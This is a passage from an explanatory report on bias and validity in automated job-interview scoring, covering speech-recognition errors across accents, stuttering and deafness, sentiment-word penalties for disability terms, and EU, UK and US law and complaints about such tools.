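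The ranking of accents by error rate differs on other recordings. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) reports more errors for Chinese and Vietnamese speakers and fewer for Hindi speakers, whereas Ginjala and colleagues found Indian accents among the hardest. An employer therefore can't rely on a general ranking of accents and has to test its own software on people like its applicants.

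Some speech recognition errors come from particular features of a dialect. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, studied two features of that dialect in 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers. Omitting "is" or "are", as in "She happy", raised the error rate of the whole utterance. Shortening the consonants at the end of a word, so that "test" sounds like "tes'", mainly led the software to get that word wrong. Larger or better-trained versions of the software made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

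Answer length also affects transcription accuracy. In *CARB* (2026), error rates rose with the strength of the speaker's accent and reached 34–68% on single-word answers. Giving the software context reduced errors, especially for medium and heavy accents, but also made it more likely to replace a wrong answer with the expected one. In an interview that tests knowledge, a candidate could get credit for an answer she never gave.

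### Deaf candidates and candidates who stutter

Speech recognition accuracy varies widely among deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026) tested how well Amazon's Alexa recognized what they said when speaking naturally. Alexa made no errors for half of them and got everything wrong for two. Error rates for the others ranged from 0.61% to 30.91%, so an average would describe few of these people well. A long interview answer would probably be harder to transcribe than a request to a voice assistant.

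Stuttering roughly doubles the transcription error rate. Sridhar and Wu (2025), in *J-j-j-just Stutter*, ran Whisper on 2,621 three-second clips from podcasts with people who stutter. The largest version's error rate was 23% on fluent clips and 42% on stuttered ones. Both rates are high partly because such short clips give the software little context.

Whisper also invented text in 2.9% of the stuttered clips, compared with 0.9% of the fluent ones. The rate was 6.9% for clips in which the speaker repeated a sound. In one, "aircraft hummin" became "aircraft handguns", and in another the software wrote "oink" six times. This is a large improvement on the previous version, which invented text in 14% of stuttered clips.

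The same speech can be transcribed correctly in more than one way. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) gives the example of a stuttered phrase that one system writes as "and I got it" and another as "and i got i i got it". A speech therapist may want the repetitions, but a word-list tool would count each repeated word. Suppose a candidate says "I was afraid, but happy to try". TextBlob averages the scores for "afraid" (−0.6) and "happy" (+0.8) and returns +0.1. If she stutters and says "afraid" three times, and the transcript keeps all three, the score falls to −0.25.

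### What transcription errors do to interview scores

A modest error rate can often affect a word-list score, because the score depends on so few words. Suppose an answer contains ten words that TextBlob would recognise, and every word is equally likely to go wrong. The chance of at least one error among the ten is:

chance = 1 − (1 − word error rate)¹⁰

At Qwen3-ASR's error rates, this comes to 25% for White speakers and 59% for Black speakers. These figures are rough because the formula treats every error as a missing or wrong word, although some errors are added words.

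Trained models seem to be less affected by transcription errors. *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection* (Hickman, Langer and colleagues, 2025) compared human transcripts with those of four automatic methods in two sets of mock interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people. The commercial services were less accurate for some groups in nearly all comparisons by race, sex and whether English was the speaker's first language. But when the researchers trained models on each kind of transcript, the errors caused no meaningful bias in the interview scores.

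This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it supports the developers of trained models. These models combine many features, some of which, such as the length of the answer, change little when a few words are transcribed wrongly. But the comparisons did not separate out deaf candidates or those who stutter, whose transcription error rates can be much higher. Training on each kind of transcript may also have let the models adjust to that transcript's usual errors. An employer who switched transcription services without retraining the model would lose that advantage.

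Transcription errors can also influence the people who review the scores. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026), in *Lost in Transcription*, showed 207 Americans short talks by South Asian men, with accurate or faulty subtitles. An AI voice generator gave the same speakers an American or an Indian accent. On a five-point scale, speakers with accurate subtitles averaged 3.88 with the American accent and 3.98 with the Indian one. Faulty subtitles lowered these ratings to 3.43 and 3.48, even though the viewers could hear the speakers.

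The viewers penalised both accents about equally, but an employer's software might produce faulty subtitles more often for one accent than the other. The faulty subtitles in the study came from the least accurate of seven services, with an average error rate of 31%, so subtitles from better software would probably have a smaller effect. A recruiter who checks a low score against a bad transcript may still mistake the software's errors for the candidate's.

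### Emotions expressed by men

Sentiment tools can mis-score a group even when the transcript is perfect. Smirnov and colleagues tested classifiers on 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social network whose users tag each post with their own mood. Every type of classifier they tried, including VADER, LIWC and nine language models, made more errors on posts by men. No planned comparison showed a significantly higher error rate for women. The researchers did not test TextBlob or the largest commercial language models.

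They also calculated how large a false difference between men and women these errors could create:

false difference = (1 − error rate for women) / (1 − error rate for men) − 1

If the error rate is 20% for women and 25% for men, a classifier will find the emotion about 7% more often in women's posts, even if men feel it just as often. The average false difference was 24% for excitement, 12% for nervousness and 5% for anger.

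The effect on hiring could favor either men or women. An employer looking for enthusiasm might overlook it in men, while one that rejects nervous candidates might reject too many women. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because people write differently on a site for sharing feelings than they speak in a job interview.

### Sentences that mention a disability

Word lists can penalise a candidate for mentioning a disability. In *Automated Ableism*, Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023) ran TextBlob on the sentence "My neighbour is a tall person", which scored 0. Replacing "tall" with "beautiful" raised the score to 0.85, and replacing it with "blind" lowered it to −0.50.

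The researchers then put different terms into ten sentence patterns, such as "I am a … student", and measured how much each kind of term changed the score.

| Terms added | Change in TextBlob | Change in VADER |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday terms, such as "deaf", "blind" and "autistic" | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Clinical terms, such as "hearing loss" and "depression" | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| Terms for people without a disability | 0.00 | +0.01 |

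The two tools penalise different terms, probably because their lists contain different kinds of words. TextBlob's adjective-heavy list includes "blind" but not "visual impairment". *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (2021) likewise found that TextBlob gave a negative score to "autistic" but not to "autism". It also traced the negative score for "mentally handicapped" to the word "mental". A candidate for a mental health job could therefore lose points for naming her profession.

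Suppose a candidate says, "I am blind, and I was happy to lead the team." If TextBlob scores only the words "blind" and "happy", the sentence gets +0.15. Without "I am blind", it would get +0.8. The candidate's achievement and feeling about it are the same in both versions, but the first also discloses a disability that the employer may need to know about to arrange the job properly.

In a longer answer, the penalty is smaller. If ten recognised words average +0.2, adding "blind" lowers the score to about +0.14. But an employer who ranks many similar answers could still easily reject someone over a difference of that size.

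African American English creates a different problem for word lists, mainly because transcription software may mishear the shortened word endings that Mojarad and Tang studied. "Honest" ends in a consonant cluster that speakers may shorten, and a candidate would lose the +0.6 it scores in TextBlob if the software mistook it for another word. The dialect's grammar alone may do little harm. "She happy" and "She is happy" should both score +0.8, because TextBlob doesn't score "is".

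### Voices and faces

Prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech, varies for reasons unrelated to emotion. People with Parkinson's disease often speak quietly and with little change in pitch, and some autistic people have unusual intonation. Emotion recognisers learn to associate a quiet, slow voice with sadness, so they could easily mislabel a quiet, slow-speaking candidate as sad. A personality model that associates loud, fast speech with extraversion could also give that candidate a lower extraversion score. Average accuracy is unlikely to reveal these errors, because people with unusual voices make up a small part of most test sets.

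Adding voice and face data can also change the results for men and women while barely improving accuracy. In *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) collected mock interviews from 733 people and had trained assistants rate how hireable each person was. They selected 262 men and 262 women with nearly equal average ratings and trained models to predict those ratings.

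To check fairness, they supposed that an employer hired the top 10% and calculated the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = lower group's selection rate / higher group's selection rate

If an employer hires 3 of 50 men and 7 of 50 women, the hiring rates are 6% and 14%, a ratio of 0.43. The four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact.

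| Features | Correlation with ratings | How much higher the correlation was for women | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Voice | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Face and movement | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| All | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Adding vocal and facial data to the words increased the correlation by only 0.01, but the gap in accuracy between men and women more than doubled, and the adverse impact ratio fell below four-fifths.

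The fall in the ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. If an employer chose 52 of these 524 people at random, the ratio would average about 0.82, because chance usually favours one sex slightly and the ratio always divides the lower selection rate by the higher. The 0.87 for words is therefore no sign of a problem, and the 0.76 for all the features could also be due to chance. Repeating each test 100 times doesn't rule this out, because every repetition used the same people. The 0.52 for the face and movement is much harder to attribute to chance.

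Booth and colleagues also removed the features that best predicted a person's gender. In the model that used words, voice and face, this eliminated the average gap in accuracy and raised the ratio from 0.76 to 0.87, but lowered the correlation from 0.46 to 0.38. An employer could get almost the same ratio, and a correlation of 0.45, by using the original words-only model.

### How much a weak score improves hiring

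Even a score that treats every group alike may do little to identify good workers. Suppose scores and job performance both follow a bell curve and are linearly related. If an employer hires the top 20%, their scores are on average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean of all applicants. The expected gain in performance is:

expected gain = criterion validity × average score of those hired

With HireVue's validity of 0.24, this is 0.24 × 1.40, or 0.34 standard deviations. The average person hired would perform better than about 63% of all applicants, compared with 50% if the employer hired at random.

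The table compares this with the earlier rough estimate for TextBlob polarity and with the average validity of structured human interviews. The last column shows how many of the people hired would be among the top 20% of performers.

| Method | Validity | Expected gain | Hires who are top performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Polarity | 0.045 | 0.06 | 22% |
| HireVue's software | 0.24 | 0.34 | 30% |
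| Human interviewers | 0.32 | 0.45 | 34% |

A gain of 0.34 can be worth a lot to a company that hires thousands of people, but the company would still reject 70% of the applicants who would have been its best workers. If it used polarity scores, it would reject 78% of them, only slightly fewer than the 80% it would reject by choosing at random.

The calculation assumes that the employer uses only this score and that everyone who receives an offer accepts it. If the strongest applicants tend to go elsewhere, the gain will be smaller.

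### How a gap in scores becomes a gap in hiring

A small difference between two groups' average scores can produce a large difference in how many are hired. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and the employer uses one cut-off for everyone. The table shows the percentage of the lower-scoring group that passes, with the adverse impact ratio in brackets.

| Gap in average scores, in standard deviations | 50% of the higher group passes | 20% passes | 5% passes |
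|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 44% (0.89) | 16% (0.82) | 3.7% (0.74) |
| 0.20 | 42% (0.84) | 15% (0.74) | 3.2% (0.65) |
| 0.50 | 31% (0.62) | 9% (0.45) | 1.6% (0.32) |

The gaps of 0.14 and 0.20 are the largest disadvantages that HireVue's researchers found for any group in their two kinds of sample. If 20% of the higher-scoring group passes, a gap of 0.14 just meets the four-fifths rule and a gap of 0.20 does not. If only 5% passes, neither gap meets it. A vendor can't promise that a score will meet the rule at every employer, because the ratio of the groups' pass rates depends on how selective the employer is.

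A gap of 0.50 standard deviations breaks the rule even when half of the higher-scoring group passes. Mentioning a disability could lower a TextBlob score by roughly this much. In the earlier example, the word "blind" lowered an answer's polarity by about 0.06. If answers with ten recognised words differed only through random variation in those words, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.13, based on the formula and word-score spread from the section on accuracy. The drop would then be about half a standard deviation, enough to cut a 20% chance of passing to 9%. Real answers also differ in topic and style, which would widen the spread and make the drop relatively smaller.

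Groups can have unequal pass rates even if their average scores are the same, so an audit that compares only averages would miss the difference. Suppose software gets less usable information from one group's answers and gives more of its members middling scores. If that group's scores are 80% as spread out as the other group's, only about 14.6% of its members will pass a cut-off that 20% of the other group passes, a ratio of 0.73. The group's best candidates lose most, because the software can't distinguish them from average ones.

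A low ratio between two groups' selection rates doesn't prove that the software mis-scored anyone, since the groups may differ in the skill the job requires. An employer can also meet the four-fifths rule with scores that are wrong for individuals in both groups. To detect mis-scoring, researchers need to compare people who are equally good at the job, or at least people whom humans rated equally, as Booth and colleagues did.

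### Candidates who adapt to the software

People change how they speak when they expect software to misunderstand them. Mojarad and Tang cite research in which African Americans adjusted their speech so that voice recognition would work. Kadoma and colleagues cite a study that calls such adjustment "invisible labor". A candidate who has to monitor her accent has less attention left for answering the question.

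The interviewer may also affect how candidates perform. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters judged all the interviews and decided whom to hire. AI-led interviews produced 12% more job offers, contrary to professional recruiters' predictions. Applicants may have answered the AI differently, or it may have asked better follow-up questions. Because people made the decisions, the experiment doesn't show how candidates behave when software scores them.

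Candidates who know that software is counting positive words can exploit it easily. The number of extra phrases needed to raise a TextBlob score is:

extra phrases = k × (target − current score) / (score of each phrase − target)

k is the number of words or phrases that TextBlob already recognises in the answer. "Very happy" scores the maximum of 1.0. A candidate would have to say it eight times to raise the polarity of an answer with 20 recognised words (k = 20) from −0.1 to +0.2 (20 × 0.3 / 0.8 = 7.5, rounded up). The repetition would sound strange to a human listener, but an automated interview may be scored without anyone listening to it.

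Avoiding words that TextBlob scores as negative is a less conspicuous way to raise a score. "I worked hard" scores −0.29, while "I made an effort" should score 0 if TextBlob recognises none of its words. A candidate could learn a few such substitutions in an afternoon, or ask a language model to rewrite her prepared answers.

If only some candidates do this, they take places from the others. Suppose a tenth of the applicants raise their scores by one standard deviation, and the employer still hires the top 20%. About 51% of the applicants who raised their scores would be hired, compared with 17% of everyone else. Those with raised scores would fill about a quarter of the jobs without being any better at the work.

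An employer can reduce this advantage by telling all candidates what the software measures, but that also makes a word count easier to exploit. Explaining the criteria is less of a problem when the software checks for a relevant example or a correct answer, because a candidate who improves her answer in those ways has given better evidence.

### Whether human interviewers do better

Employers who use this software can reply that human interviewers are also biased and inconsistent, and the evidence partly supports them. In Smirnov and colleagues' study, human readers who did not know the writers' sex got 27.8% of their answers wrong for descriptions by men and 23.6% for those by women. People therefore share the software's difficulty with men's emotions, and the software's difficulty may come partly from human labels.

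People also disagree a great deal about individual candidates. In Booth and colleagues' study, about four assistants rated each person, and their average ratings had a reliability of 0.67. This implies a reliability of only about 0.34 for one assistant's rating, so a candidate's result could depend heavily on which assistant watched the video. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because interviewers can give different weight to the same strengths and weaknesses. *To Trust, or Not to Trust?* (2019) calls this subjectivity and distinguishes it from bias.

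Kadoma and colleagues expected participants to give lower ratings to speakers with an Indian accent but did not find this effect. The participants were rating talks, not choosing an employee, so the result provides little evidence about bias in hiring.

Direct comparisons suggest that well-built software can match human raters. *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection* (Koenig et al., 2023) draws on six projects from real selection systems and concludes that machine learning can score written and spoken answers as accurately and reliably as people, with little or no adverse impact. HireVue, which publishes a copy of the paper on its website, has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The 2025 transcription study also found that the trained models did not meaningfully widen the group differences already present in the human ratings.

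Agreement between software and human raters can't show whether the software is fairer than the raters. *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (2023) describes a mock-interview study in which software often rated men much higher than women on qualities such as enthusiasm and competence. The researchers suspected that gender stereotypes had influenced the human scores used to train the software.

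Consistent scoring also has a drawback, because one developer's mistake can get a candidate rejected at many companies. Suppose a candidate with a 20% chance of passing applies to ten employers. If ten interviewers judge her independently, she has an 89% chance of passing at least once. If all ten employers use the same software, questions and cut-off, and she gives the same answers, her chance remains 20%. The real difference is smaller, since interviewers share some prejudices and employers differ in what they ask.

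Software is, however, easier to test and correct than an interviewer. Venkit and colleagues could change one word in a sentence and measure how the score changed. An interviewer would notice such a test and might answer differently the next day. Booth and colleagues could remove the features that revealed a candidate's sex, which an interviewer can't ignore at will.

This advantage helps only if someone runs the tests and acts on the results. TextBlob's score for "blind" has been easy to check for years. An employer who still ranks candidates by polarity can't excuse the penalty by pointing out that some interviewers are prejudiced too.

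## What the law allows and what has been challenged

Employers in the European Union may not use software that infers candidates' emotions from their voices, but may score the tone of a transcript of the same answers. The United States has no federal law against either practice. Candidates there rely mainly on a few state laws and on disability and discrimination law, part of which the federal government has stopped enforcing.

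### The European ban on inferring emotions at work

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. It applies to vendors and employers. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) puts the maximum fine at 7% of annual worldwide turnover.

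The AI Act's article on emotion recognition in the workplace doesn't mention job candidates, but the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret "workplace" to include selection and hiring, because employers already have more power than candidates at that stage. They list emotion recognition during recruitment and during a probationary period as banned uses.

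The article doesn't mention biometric data either. The Commission takes that limit from the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system, which infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice, heartbeat or way of typing. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, counts such data as biometric only if it can identify the person. The AI Act has no such condition, so a vendor can't avoid the ban by showing that its voice measurements are anonymous.

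A court might not accept that the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A rejected candidate could argue that lawmakers chose not to use an available defined term in the ban, and so meant to cover emotions inferred from any source, including words. An employer could reply that the Act's preamble refers to biometric data when it explains the dangers of inferring emotions. The employer's argument seems stronger, but nobody can be sure until the Court decides.

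A vendor can't avoid the ban by calling an emotion something else. The Commission says that software which detects an "angry attitude" from biometric data is still inferring an emotion. Software may record that a candidate smiled or raised her voice, but may not infer from this that she is happy or angry. The ban doesn't cover detecting pain or tiredness, which count as physical states.

The medical exception covers only treatment with certified medical devices, and the safety exception covers only threats to life and health, not to property. Neither allows an employer to monitor general stress or look for burnout. An employer may use emotion recognition to train staff if the personnel department never sees the results and they have no effect on anyone's job. By the same reasoning, a candidate could probably use such software to practise for an interview if the employer could not see the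 results.

The ban protects workers and candidates but not customers. A call centre may use software to detect anger in callers' voices, but not in its employees' voices.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025, but that none had announced any enforcement about a year after the ban took effect. The lack of cases could mean that employers are complying, or that candidates don't know what the software measured.

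### How the Act treats three kinds of score

The table applies the Commission's interpretation to systems like those in the earlier sections. "High-risk" is the Act's term for a system that is legal but subject to strict duties.

| System | Biometric data? | Banned in hiring? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion from the voice | Yes | Yes | The ban takes priority |
| Polarity from a transcript | No | No | Yes, if it counts as an AI system |
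| Personality from words | No | No | Yes |
| Personality from the voice or face | Yes | Only if the system also infers emotions | Yes, if not banned |

An employer in the EU who used Kamakaev and Mahbub's interview system would have to remove its voice-emotion component, even if it counted for little in the final score. They would also have to remove any "nervousness" score based on pitch or pauses, because the European Commission treats anxiety as an emotion.

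The law can treat two nearly identical inferences differently. Bellver-Soler and colleagues found that an audio language model may detect emotion largely from the words. An employer who used such a model to detect candidates' emotions from recordings would break the ban, while one who used it on transcripts probably wouldn't. The ban therefore protects candidates from having their voices used this way, but it doesn't protect them from inaccurate guesses about their feelings.

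The Commission says that software which infers emotion from written text, for instance to define the tone of an article, doesn't use biometric data. An interview transcript isn't quite the same, because it begins as a voice recording. But the Commission also says that the ban covers inferring emotions from the way a person types, which suggests that it distinguishes what people express from how they physically express it. On that view, the ban covers analysis of a candidate's tone of voice but not polarity scores computed from her words.

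Punctuation could carry information about a candidate's voice into a score that supposedly depends only on words. If transcription software adds an exclamation mark because the candidate sounded excited, the mark can change TextBlob's score. A regulator would probably ignore one exclamation mark, but might object to a transcript with labels such as "nervous laugh".

The Act's duties for high-risk systems may not apply to TextBlob, because the Act covers only AI systems and excludes software that follows rules defined solely by people. Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* lists basic data processing and classical heuristics, or rules of thumb, among the exclusions. TextBlob's default program uses fixed word scores and handwritten rules, so it seems to be excluded too.

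There is also a reasonable case that TextBlob is an AI system, because software assigned some of the word scores in its list. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) state that inference can take place while developers build a system as well as when people use it. They also count older language programs based on encoded grammatical knowledge as AI.

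TextBlob's optional analyzer is much more clearly AI, because it was trained on labelled film reviews. The Commission gives a spam filter trained in much the same way, on labelled emails, as an example of AI. A developer might therefore change TextBlob's legal status by changing one setting. But an interview product that uses TextBlob usually also includes speech recognition or a language model, and a regulator would probably judge the product as a whole.

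Conscientiousness and extraversion are traits, not emotions, so a system that infers them from words falls outside the ban. Hickman and colleagues' models also used the voice and face, which are sources of biometric data, but they predicted traits directly, so the ban doesn't clearly cover such models. However, scoring emotional stability from signs of anxiety in the voice would be risky.

EMMR would face much greater legal risk because it infers emotions from the face and voice as a step in producing its personality ratings, even if the recruiter sees only the ratings.

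### When the European duties on hiring systems begin

An amendment to the EU AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk hiring systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, also gives the later date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The delay doesn't affect the ban on inferring emotions, because the amendment leaves existing prohibitions in force, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

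From December 2027, the duties will include managing risks, checking data quality, providing information about the system and arranging human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe a system that scores applicants' written or spoken answers and ranks the applicants to decide whom to invite to an interview. The Commission classifies it as high-risk and says none of the Act's exceptions apply.

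A vendor can still have these duties when a recruiter makes the final decision. Under the Commission's draft, a score only has to influence the decision appreciably, for example by putting some candidates higher on a list. HireVue's competency scores would almost certainly meet that test if recruiters used them to decide whose recordings to watch, as in the company's own example.

The Commission published the draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* says the final version is due by the end of the year.

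The GDPR limits purely automated decisions that significantly affect people. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score can count as an automated decision even if another organisation makes the final choice. A candidate might be able to use the same argument if a recruiter rejected them because of a low interview score without watching the recording.

### What the UK regulator found

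The UK is outside the AI Act, but its data protection law applies to interview scores. In November 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces that law, published audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others collected far more personal information than they needed and kept it indefinitely. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part.

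Some tools also guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity, sometimes from only a name. The regulator said such guesses were too inaccurate for monitoring bias and that companies often made them without a lawful basis. But vendors need to know candidates' characteristics to check whether a score treats groups fairly. HireVue's researchers had to rely on such guesses in their 2024 study. Asking candidates to volunteer the information would be more accurate, although some would refuse.

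The audits did not focus on emotion detection in video interviews, so they don't show that such products are acceptable. In 2022, the regulator had warned organisations about emotion analysis and said it had not yet seen any emotion AI technology that met data protection requirements.

### American disability and discrimination law

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) limits interview scores in three ways:

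- Before making a conditional job offer, an employer may not ask about disabilities or require a medical examination.
- The employer must make reasonable adjustments, such as captions for a deaf candidate.
- If a selection method tends to screen out disabled people, the employer must show that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.

An employer that uses TextBlob polarity scores to assess candidates could easily break the rule on screening out disabled people, because TextBlob lowers the score for using the word "blind". The employer would have to explain why a lower score made someone less suitable for the job, and no study shows that polarity predicts performance.

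Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, sex, religion and national origin. Candidates have traditionally been able to sue over intentional discrimination or over disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral method harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. Disparate impact is the more useful claim against an interview score, because developers seldom intend their software to transcribe some accents less accurately than others.

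The federal government now largely rejects disparate-impact claims. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) told its offices to close by 30 September 2025 any investigation based only on disparate impact. One worker sued the agency that October for closing her case.

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department went further and concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. Its main argument, according to Parsons Behle's *DOJ issues opinion stating EEOC disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional* (2026), is that employers who are liable for unequal results alone will make decisions based on race to protect themselves. The department still accepts unequal results as evidence of hidden intent. Supporters of disparate-impact claims can answer that employers can instead protect themselves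 by using methods that predict job performance.

The Department of Justice states in *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* that an employer need only show that a hiring method is reasonable or useful, or that it helps serve a valid business purpose. The person who sues must show that the specific method caused the unequal results and identify an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap.

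Candidates would struggle to prove the cause because they rarely know which part of the software lowered their score. It may be easier to identify an alternative, such as scoring only the words. In Booth and colleagues' study, adding the voice and face to a words-only model barely improved its agreement with human ratings and may have widened the gap in selection rates between men and women. The study didn't measure job performance, but an employer's own records could provide better evidence of the same kind.

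The DOJ's opinion on Title VII binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026). Title VII itself hasn't changed, and Zheliabovskii notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026) that private disparate-impact suits remain possible. The opinion also doesn't remove the ADA's separate rule on screening out disabled people.

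The opinion can complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unequal results, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Stopping would be risky because private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring cases, and an employer that hasn't tested its software won't know how strong a case against it might be.

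### Illinois's rules on interviews and biometric data

Since 2020, Illinois has required employers to tell candidates before a video interview that AI may analyse it, explain how the AI works and which general types of characteristics it uses, and get their consent. If an employer relies only on AI to decide who gets an in-person interview, it must also report data on applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. The law doesn't require the AI's scores to be valid, but an employer that scores candidates on how positive their words are would have to disclose this, and some might stop to avoid the embarrassment.

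A broader Illinois law took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups, and requires them to give notice that they use AI. Candidates don't have to prove intent, so the state law preserves much of the protection that the federal government has stopped enforcing. Its definition of AI closely resembles the EU's, so employers and candidates in Illinois could also dispute whether a simple word list counts as AI.

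Another Illinois law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry. A transcript is neither. Pitch and loudness measurements are harder to classify, because a company could argue that they describe how someone spoke without forming a voiceprint. In 2022, people who had taken HireVue interviews sued the company under this law, alleging that it had collected their facial geometry without proper consent. A federal judge allowed the main claims to proceed in 2024 but did not decide whether HireVue had broken the law.

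### The Emotify complaint

On 6 October 2026, the ACLU (2026), an American civil liberties group, and its Northern California affiliate asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation. The complaint is mainly about Emotify, which Criteria sells as a test of emotional intelligence. Candidates interpret facial expressions and match them to descriptions of emotions. Emotify is therefore closer to an ability test such as the MSCEIT than to a polarity score, and it doesn't infer what the candidate feels.

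The ACLU alleges that Emotify closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism and related conditions. It argues that Emotify is therefore likely to reveal a disability, so employers who use it before making a job offer would be conducting an illegal medical examination or disability inquiry. It also argues that the test may screen out autistic people who could do the job. Both arguments rely on the ADA and California's Fair Employment and Housing Act.

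An older case, *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), gives the medical-examination argument some support. A federal appeals court held that a well-known personality test was a medical examination, even though the employer said it was measuring traits, not looking for illness. But psychologists had designed that test partly to detect mental illness, and Criteria could answer that a test of reading faces doesn't become medical just because doctors use a similar task.

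If Emotify is a medical examination, an employer can't legally use it before making a job offer, even if it predicts job performance. Evidence that it does would help only against the argument that it unfairly screens people out, and mainly for jobs that depend on reading faces. A more valid test of emotional intelligence can therefore carry a greater legal risk than a meaningless polarity score, because measuring how people perceive emotions may also reveal a disability.

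These are allegations, and the ACLU's announcement includes neither pass rates for autistic candidates nor a reply from Criteria. The ACLU also says that Criteria's AI video interviews may work less well for disabled applicants, people with accents, and Black, Latino and Indigenous speakers. The department does not appear to have published any findings as of early December 2026.

### A deaf applicant's interview at Intuit

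An earlier complaint concerns a deaf, Indigenous woman, known as D.K., who worked in customer service at the software company Intuit. According to HR Dive, she had to use HireVue's video platform when she applied for a promotion. The ACLU and other groups filed the complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC on 19 March 2025 (Public Justice, *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology*, 2025).

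D.K. says she asked for captions written by a person, but Intuit refused and told her that HireVue's software included subtitles. New England Biz Law Update (2025) reports her account that she found no subtitles when the interview began, had to rely on her web browser's automatic captions, and was then rejected by Intuit. She says she received feedback, which she believes software wrote, that she should "practice active listening" and give more concise answers.

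HireVue called the complaint meritless and said that Intuit had not used HireVue's AI assessment for this job. Intuit also denied the allegations and said that it provides reasonable accommodations to applicants. The parties disagree about whether software scored the interview. If it didn't, the claim about biased scoring fails, but the claim about captions doesn't depend on scoring. The EEOC's order to close cases based only on disparate impact shouldn't affect the captions claim either.

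Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, warns in its guide *AI screening systems face fresh scrutiny* that companies face legal risks even if their software disadvantages a group unintentionally. No agency seems to have published a finding on D.K.'s complaint.

### Personality, honesty and the vendor's liability

In 2024, the ACLU filed another complaint, this time with the Federal Trade Commission, about software that looks for personality traits in interview answers. Aon, a professional-services company, sells a personality test called ADEPT-15 and a video interview that uses AI to find remarks related to the same traits, according to Legal Dive. The ACLU objects to measuring traits such as "positivity" and "emotional awareness", which it says are not clearly relevant to most jobs and overlap with the medical understanding of autism, depression and anxiety. Aon replied that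 its assessments follow legal and professional guidelines and that clients use them alongside other checks.

The complaint against Aon is the closest of these challenges to a case about polarity. Someone with depression may well describe her work in less cheerful words, regardless of how good she is at it. The ACLU would still need evidence that this lowers the scores of people with depression, because an overlap between two descriptions doesn't show how large the effect is.

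The issue in *Baker v. CVS* was whether an interview score could be a lie-detector test. Massachusetts bans employers from using lie detectors on applicants and requires job applications to include a notice about the ban. The law covers polygraphs and any other device or written examination whose results are used to judge honesty. Brendan Baker recorded a HireVue interview for the pharmacy chain CVS in 2021. He alleged that software had analysed his face and voice and that the result was partly a judgement of his integrity.

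CVS argued that Baker had suffered no injury and could not sue over the missing notice. A federal judge disagreed in February 2024 and let the case continue. The two sides then settled, and no court in the case decided whether the score was a lie-detector test. Such a claim would be unlikely to succeed against a polarity score, which isn't meant to measure honesty. It would be much stronger against a score for honesty-humility, one of the traits in the AVI-Personality interviews.

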